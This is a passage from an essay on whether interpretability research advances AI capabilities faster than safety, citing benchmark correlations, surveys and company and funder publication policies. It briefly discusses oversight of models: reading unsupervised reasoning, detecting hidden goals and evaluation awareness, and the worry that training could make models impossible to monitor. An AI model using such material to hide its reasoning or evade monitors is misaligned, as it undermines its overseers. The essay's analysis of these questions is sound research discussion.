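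Interpretability researchers have sometimes assessed the net effect of their work without estimating it numerically. For example, *Representation Engineering* (2023), which introduced methods for reading and controlling concepts in a model's activations, includes a questionnaire on how the work affects the balance between safety and capabilities. On safety, the paper says the work mainly improves transparency and control. It also says that people may worry less about deceptive AI as a result, and that developers or countries may then race harder.

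The largest attempt at measurement is about safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to show progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether these tests measure anything other than capabilities. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, and they used it as a single capability score.

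Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are exactly reversed. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with capabilities |
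|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
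| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capabilities. A company could raise its scores on those just by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

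Verbal arguments were also poor predictors of which safety tests would correlate with capabilities. One could argue that resistance to adversarial inputs, which people design to fool a model, is separate from intelligence or that it is part of intelligence, and each argument was right for some tests. ANLI, an older adversarial benchmark, had an 81.5% correlation with capabilities, while the jailbreak tests had negative correlations. This is a reason to be wary of sorting interpretability projects by how safe their subjects sound.

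In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues did not test interpretability because transparency research lacked well-established benchmarks. Their findings bear on some problems that interpretability researchers try to solve. More capable models tended to hallucinate less, with a correlation of 56.7% on one set of tests, but they were more sycophantic.

These correlations are mostly evidence about s. If larger models will hallucinate less anyway, a method that reduces hallucinations now may advance safety by only a few months. A method that reduces sycophancy is harder to replace by scaling up models. Ren and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from Sutton's bitter lesson, advising safety researchers to focus on problems that will persist or appear as models grow. By that standard, Goodfire's work on sycophancy looks more valuable than its work on hallucinations, at least if the pattern in the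 2024 models still holds.

### What such measurements miss

Even if a benchmark correlates with capability across models, a method that improves the benchmark may not improve capability. Ren and colleagues give an example from calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across models. But they can still reasonably use it to compare two calibration methods on one model. So the finding that capable models hallucinate less doesn't show that every method for reducing hallucinations makes models more capable.

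The two-step test avoids this problem by measuring the method directly, but it has trouble accounting for the effects of making a model more useful. *Features as Rewards* would pass the test easily, but general benchmarks don't show how much more a company could earn from a model that hallucinates less, or how much of the extra money it would spend on training a stronger one.

More seriously, the test measures only what a method does when its inventors try it. When Anthropic published its work on induction heads, a test of large models would have found no gain in capabilities, but the finding later helped inspire H3. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* also credits induction heads with directly influencing the way Mamba adjusts to its input. In the formula for c, the test can give some idea of C for existing uses, but it can't predict who will pick up the idea later or what they will build.

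Researchers could repeat the measurements after a few years, and Ren and colleagues want people to reassess safety benchmarks as training methods change. New measurements would improve estimates for the whole field but would come too late for the paper in question, because nobody can reliably withdraw an idea once it is online.

### Does a small workforce favour safety?

One reader of Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought that publishing interpretability research should be good for relative progress unless it helps capabilities unusually much, because very few people work on interpretability and very many work on capabilities. The reader thought this much simpler consideration outweighed most of the others.

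*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent researchers work on technical AI safety, with interpretability among the three largest categories. Suppose, for illustration, that 30,000 people work on capabilities and that each field advances in proportion to its workforce. For each year of work, one more safety researcher would then bring safety forward by about 0.6 days (365/600), and one more capabilities researcher would bring capabilities forward by about 0.012 days (365/30,000). An interpretability researcher who contributes as much to safety as the average safety researcher would have to contribute 50 times as much to capabilities as the average capabilities researcher for the two effects to be equal.

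That is a strong argument, though it depends on headcount being a good measure of progress. Capabilities research also needs enormous amounts of computing power, so adding people may help it even less than the calculation implies. But the advantage shrinks as safety research grows. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical safety researchers has been growing by about 21% a year. At that rate it would double in less than four years, and each new researcher would then increase the total by half as large a percentage.

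The reply is that the workforce matters differently once a finding is public. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that most readers of a widely published paper will care more about capabilities than alignment, even if alignment researchers read it more carefully. But a large audience makes little difference if the finding helps each reader only slightly. A tool that makes every developer 0.1% more productive speeds up capabilities by about 0.1%, or a third of a day a year, whether there are 3,000 developers or 30,000.

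But a large audience matters a great deal if one reader can turn the finding into something that everybody copies. Suppose each reader has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing that. With N readers, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ᴺ

The chance of a breakthrough is about 0.6% for 600 safety researchers and 26% for 30,000 capabilities researchers. For the two chances to be equal, each safety researcher would need to be about 50 times as likely to produce a breakthrough as each capabilities researcher. The small safety workforce is therefore a good reason to expect ordinary interpretability work to favour safety, but not to expect the same of the rare paper that might change how people build networks.

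Recruitment complicates both arguments. An academic at the University of Melbourne commented that largely the same people can do interpretability and capabilities research, and that they will publish something either way, so persuading them to switch to interpretability looks like progress. The academic conceded that recruits would be drawn to work useful for both safety and capabilities. Another commenter thought that seeking prestige among capabilities researchers was like drinking from a "poisoned well", because they would give the most credit to whatever helped them most. If that happened, the field would gain people, but its typical project would become more useful to developers.

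### Guesses, a bet and a survey

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published estimate of both s and c for interpretability. The closest comparison is Christiano's wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The calculation from trends in compute and algorithms gives about two days a year if interpretability inspired 1% of algorithmic progress, but nobody has measured that percentage.

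In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one participant guessed that publishing norms like those under discussion could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%, and that this could raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%, depending on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Another participant, who disagreed, doubted that more than a few individuals have a substantial effect on capabilities and thought the proposed caution would do more harm than good.

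The two participants couldn't settle this directly, so they discussed a bet on something easier to check. Someone would ask good machine-learning engineers which ten things to read to get better at their jobs, and the bet was on whether any of Olah's interpretability work would make the combined top ten. The sceptic put the odds at about four to one against. The other participant wouldn't bet at even odds but would at two to one.

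In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues studied how interpretability affects other research on language. They built a network of 185,384 papers linked by citations, starting from two leading conferences, and surveyed 138 people in the field. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside interpretability. Among respondents who didn't work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas.

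Most respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability gave it less credit than those who didn't, perhaps because they had also read the less successful papers. Respondents thought interpretability mattered most for research on bias, which is closer to safety, and on reasoning, which is closer to capabilities. They thought it mattered least for engineering large language models, where 31% considered it unimportant.

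The citations show a similar pattern. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, labels some citations as highly influential. Of the 50 most cited papers from outside the field, 28 had no such citation to an interpretability paper. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* takes the study to show that the field's influence is mostly conceptual, since most citations don't credit it with a change to training, architecture or evaluation.

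This is useful evidence about who uses interpretability findings, but it probably overstates the influence of interpretability in the narrower sense. Mosbach and colleagues also counted papers that study only how models behave, including collections of test questions about stereotypes. But they started from conference papers, so they may have missed influential research published on LessWrong or Anthropic's website, where much of the mechanistic work appeared.

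Mosbach and colleagues asked whether progress would have been slower without interpretability research, but not by how much. Asking the designers of successful architectures how many months a finding had saved them would give at least a rough figure for c. The same survey wouldn't work for s, because it would need respondents who had already reached adequate safety, and there are none yet.

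## How do AI companies and safety funders weigh the risk?

Companies and funders have to choose which interpretability research to support, and which results to publish, without a reliable estimate of its net effect. Some have explained how they choose. Others have said little publicly about capability spillover, but they may still consider it, because a company can have good reasons to keep such judgements private.

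### Anthropic's reviews before publication

By March 2023, Olah had explained in an online comment how Anthropic decided what to publish. The company weighed each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and didn't treat any area of research as automatically safe. It sent difficult cases to a formal review of information hazards, meaning true information that could do harm if it spread. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company regarded as safe to publish.

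This is an explicit test for capability spillover, and it makes roughly the right comparison. But outsiders can't tell how much spillover Anthropic accepts or whether a review has ever stopped a paper, and the procedure may have changed since 2023. Reviewing publications also covers only part of the problem, because if Anthropic's researchers found a way to make training much cheaper, the company could keep it from competitors and still use it to build more powerful models.

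Olah said Anthropic's staff disagreed about how hard alignment would be, and on average gave roughly equal weight to optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In many pessimistic scenarios, simple safety methods appear to work and then fail. He described mechanistic interpretability as a high-risk, high-reward bet for those scenarios. It might not succeed in time, but if it did, it could show how bad the situation was and provide evidence to convince others.

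A bet like this is hard to judge by averages. Suppose a finding brings safety forward by 90 days, but only in the pessimistic third of cases, and brings powerful AI forward by 40 days in all of them. On average it gains 30 days for safety and loses 40, so it seems to fail the relative test. But if simple methods are enough in the other cases, losing 40 days there does little harm. In the pessimistic cases, the finding gains 90 days and loses 40, so it looks worthwhile.

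In his 2025 essay, Amodei was more concerned about the pace of interpretability research. He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and said Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups. He didn't discuss capability spillover when arguing for faster progress, though Anthropic may well have kept the reviews that Olah described. The company's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 looks ambitious, since it admitted in 2026 that its audits had missed serious misalignment.

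Amodei also proposed using limits on chip exports to China to give interpretability more time. He thinks the limits could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to make interpretability more reliable before building truly powerful AI. Waiting would not itself advance capabilities. But by his estimates the tools would arrive three to nine years after powerful AI, so even a two-year wait would be too short unless the research also sped up.

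He wanted governments to make companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models, but thought it was too early to require the tests themselves. Outsiders would learn something about the safety benefits from such disclosures, but not whether the same research had also improved the company's products.

### Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's bets

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a plan for making artificial general intelligence safe. The company conceded in the plan that interpretability had not yet enabled any applications crucial to safety, and concluded that the field needed more basic research. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Filan asked Albanie, who co-wrote the plan, why the company didn't give up on interpretability.

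Albanie answered that the benefits would be very large if the research worked, and that people may not have tried hard enough to find its limits. The team also let its members' judgement influence its direction, and some of them believed in interpretability. He added that a field can change when its scale changes, as when biologists get a lens with ten times the magnification. Neural networks have grown by many factors of ten, so earlier failures may be a poor guide to future results.

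He called interpretability a slightly risky bet, meaning that it might not pay off. If benefits to safety and capabilities rise together, as Hobbhahn and Chan think, there is also a risk that successful interpretability research might advance capabilities. Albanie's reasons would then justify basic research only if the expected safety benefit also outweighed the expected harm from advancing capabilities.

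Later that year, Nanda's team at the company moved towards problems on which it could measure progress. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cited Anthropic's tests of whether Claude Sonnet recognised when it was being evaluated, in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. The team also began choosing problems that suited its skills, and encouraged other researchers who shared its goals to do the same. This focus makes the safety benefit easier to measure, but not the spillover, because a method's score at finding a hidden goal doesn't show whether developers could use the method to train a stronger model.

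In 2023, Nanda proposed a test for spillover, as a personal view and not company policy. He thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without also improving people's understanding of models. He thought indirect effects, such as attracting more people to the field, were too hard to track, and worried that trying would paralyse researchers. He also thought newcomers worried about spillover far too much, since a first project without a mentor was unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental advance in capabilities.

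His test is hard to apply even to the discovery of induction heads, his own example of a worrying direct effect. It helped inspire H3, but it also taught people a lot about how transformers work, so it would arguably have passed his test.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the company's main interpretability strategy as keeping parts of a model's written reasoning free from supervision, according to Frontier Voices, a website that summarises what AI companies say. If OpenAI doesn't train a model to write acceptable thoughts, its reasoning is more likely to reflect what it actually believes. ChatGPT shows users only summaries of this reasoning, partly because their reactions to the full version could influence training. Pachocki called the approach "somewhat fragile".

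Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't require access to its internal computations, so it is closer to a black-box method. With its restriction, OpenAI still gives up a training signal, and perhaps a feature that users would like, to preserve a check on its models. The restriction addresses the worry about training against detectors, which is separate from the worry about capability spillover.

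In November 2025, OpenAI published interpretability research on language models whose weights are mostly zero, which makes the circuits behind simple tasks much easier to trace. These models cost far more to train than ordinary models of similar ability, so few developers would copy them to improve their products. Judged by its effect on model performance, this is some of the safer interpretability research, though OpenAI may not have chosen it for that reason.

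### What Goodfire sells and what it holds back

Goodfire has to earn money from interpretability itself. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* lists a $50 million funding round in April 2025, in which Anthropic took part. In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, from investors including B Capital, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* says the company was beginning to put more effort into training and hoped its methods would lead to a "paradigm shift" in how developers train and deploy models.

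When Goodfire released Ember, a tool for examining and steering models, it removed features associated with harmful content and malicious behaviour, and required safety researchers to request access to them. It also filtered user inputs and model outputs. Goodfire intended these measures to prevent misuse, and they could stop someone from amplifying a model's malicious tendencies, but they wouldn't stop a legitimate customer from learning how to build a more capable model.

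The company is more cautious about its training methods. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath said it doesn't publish all its results immediately because the research might turn out to be dangerous. If the company had already published everything except the last step, he said, it would have no way to retreat. He also admitted to commercial reasons and said this secrecy didn't come naturally to him as a scientist.

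Outsiders can't tell how much each reason matters, because both lead Goodfire to publish less. The two reasons would lead to different decisions if a customer wanted to buy an unpublished method. A company worried mainly about competitors would sell it under a confidentiality agreement, while one worried about capability spillover would refuse to sell it to the developers best able to build more powerful AI, even if they offered the most money.

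Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said in the same interview that the company's deals start in the seven-figure range. Customers in the life sciences, finance and government pay the company to help them understand or adapt models. At $1 million each, Goodfire would need 125 deals a year to earn revenue equal to a tenth of its valuation, so its investors probably expect much larger deals or a much bigger market.

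It is less clear how much of this business depends on using interpretability in training. In an online argument, one person said this use was crucial to sales, citing Goodfire's marketing and conversations with people who had worked with the company. Another replied that none of the customer work they had seen involved it, and later reported that McGrath had confirmed this. Balsam's account fits both views, since he said that much of the company's work on adapting models still used traditional training techniques, but that it wanted to move towards intentional design over time.

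McGrath and Balsam also set limits on how people should use their methods. McGrath said developers shouldn't yet use them to train a leading model, because he didn't want to disrupt Anthropic's plan to test its models with interpretability. He would first want fairly serious auditing games to show that people could still find faults in models trained this way. Balsam advised against using the methods to make a model less deceptive, and could imagine that nobody ever should.

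Balsam gave a commercial reason to trust Goodfire on this point. The company also sells monitoring tools, so it would destroy part of its own business if its training methods made models impossible to monitor. That's a fairly good reason to expect Goodfire to protect its probes, but it has no similar incentive to limit capability spillover, because customers usually want more capable models. Balsam promised that Goodfire would make "the appropriate decisions" if its techniques proved dangerous, but didn't explain what evidence would show that or who would judge it.

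### Do company researchers serve the product?

Most of these safeguards depend on people inside a company judging research the company could profit from. In 2023, participants in an online discussion disagreed about how independent Anthropic's interpretability team was.

One participant guessed that the Anthropic team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights that would help the rest of the company improve capabilities. This participant thought people are usually wrong when they claim that a team has completely different goals from its organisation, unless the team is very independent and mostly remote. Another participant would have been surprised if managers were choosing research directions or setting performance targets with capabilities in mind. The second participant thought the researchers had almost complete freedom and that Anthropic influenced them mainly through hiring and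 culture.

The first participant also described a less formal pressure on researchers to do work that excites their colleagues, and said that at an AI company the most exciting work makes AI useful for more things. The participant doubted that this was the main pressure on the team but expected it to be substantial. A third person thought Anthropic would love interpretability to make networks much better understood without making them smarter, but that a possible capabilities advantage was still part of why it supported the research.

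By then the disagreement had become quite narrow, because colleagues' enthusiasm is part of a company's culture. Albanie's account of Google DeepMind suggests that researchers there have some freedom to follow their own judgement. But a company can influence that judgement without giving orders, by hiring people who already like useful applications and praising them when they find some.

Company researchers have also published results that make interpretability look less useful, including Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders and Marks's conclusions from Anthropic's auditing game. This is good evidence against strong pressure to exaggerate the field's safety benefits. It's weaker evidence against pressure to do research that helps products, because a company that cared only about products would also want to know which tools don't work.

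AI companies' spending suggests that, as of 2025, they didn't yet see interpretability as a major shortcut to capabilities. The participant who suspected pressure argued that anyone trying to build general AI as fast as possible should do a good amount of interpretability research and would want to hire Olah. If the companies had agreed, they would probably have funded the field heavily for commercial reasons, but in 2025 Amodei was still urging his competitors to invest more. Investors' enthusiasm for Goodfire may be a sign that opinion is changing, although the company also hopes to make money from scientific discoveries.

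Casper proposed a stricter standard, under which only people with no stake in the resulting profits would do risky research. This would exclude company researchers who own shares in their employer. He also thought it was often better not to do research too risky to publish. Another contributor to the 2023 debate saw little danger in publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability research. This contributor thought the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, had more reason to worry about its relationship with AI companies.

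### Keeping research private

Some organisations have gone further than reviewing individual papers. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then led by Soares, announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default. Conjecture, a London AI safety company, published a policy in 2022 that classed projects as public, private or secret and limited who could know about each.

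Soares didn't insist that interpretability researchers do the same. He mainly wanted people to be able to say that there were reasons to keep even this research private, and he accepted that those reasons might be outweighed. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended publishing low-risk work widely, but sharing work with a high potential to advance capabilities only among a few trusted people and organisations at first.

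That advice is hard to follow across organisations because, as Bushnaq pointed out in 2023, researchers had few secure ways to share sensitive findings. He suggested vetting and non-disclosure agreements, or at least promises of secrecy kept as a matter of honour. Someone else imagined a website where researchers could choose their readers, who would legally agree not to use the work for capabilities without permission, but doubted it would work. Invitation-only workshops would be easier to arrange, and could also help recruit people without publicising every finding.

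Keeping interpretability research private can also harm safety. One commenter thought outsiders would assume the worst about a field that suddenly stopped publishing, and that new researchers would be less likely to join without an open community. Independent researchers would suffer most, because they often have no trusted group to share their work with. A company can share a finding privately among dozens of its own experts, so strict secrecy could concentrate interpretability research in the organisations with the strongest commercial reasons to use it.

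### What safety funders pay for

Outside funders can give researchers some independence from companies that sell AI. The largest recent funding offers covered technical safety research in general, including work on models' internals.

| Funder or recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving | February 2025 | About $40 million | Technical safety research in 21 areas, several of them on interpretability |
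| Schmidt Sciences | February 2025 | $10 million | The science of AI safety |
| The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15 million, rising to £27 million by February 2026 | Alignment research, including interpretability |
| Goodfire, from private investors | February 2026 | $150 million | Interpretability research and products |

Goodfire raised more than the other three programmes offered combined. The comparison is rough, because those programmes cover many other subjects and Open Philanthropy was willing to spend more if it received enough good applications. Goodfire will also spend some of its money on biology. But if investment continues on this scale, investors seeking a financial return may have more influence over interpretability than safety funders do.

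AI companies and safety funders also overlap. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences and has invested in Goodfire, and Anthropic and OpenAI support the Alignment Project. A researcher who takes safety funding therefore isn't necessarily independent of the AI industry, though these ties don't show that commercial interests affect the grants.

These budgets and lists of subjects don't show how reviewers treat capability spillover. Reviewers can reject a proposal because of it without a written rule, or apply a written rule so loosely that it has little effect. Decisions also depend on who makes them. Habryka was helping to manage the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, when he criticised Christiano's defence of RLHF. At least one of the fund's managers therefore took the danger of spillover very seriously, though his colleagues may have disagreed.

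Funders can also ask about spillover into capabilities before a project begins, instead of leaving the question to a publication review. Nanda argued in 2023 that choosing what to research matters more than deciding what to publish, because a project that would do net harm if published was probably the wrong project. Researchers who have spent a year on a discovery will find it hard to keep quiet about it.

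On application forms, funders might usefully ask how soon safety researchers and AI developers would each have something equally good without the project. They could also ask applicants to run Hendrycks and Mazeika's test on their method.

Grants to independent researchers may free them from pressure to help a product, but may also give them more reason to share their findings with every developer, because academics need publications to advance their careers. A funder could deal with this by paying for work that stays private, or by agreeing in advance that researchers may delay a paper without losing their funding.

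Refusing a grant prevents spillover only if nobody else pays for the project. If Goodfire or a leading developer would do the same research a few months later, a refusal delays capabilities by at most that long. The funder also loses the chance to require the researchers to test their method on safety problems first, or to show it to other safety researchers before developers see it.
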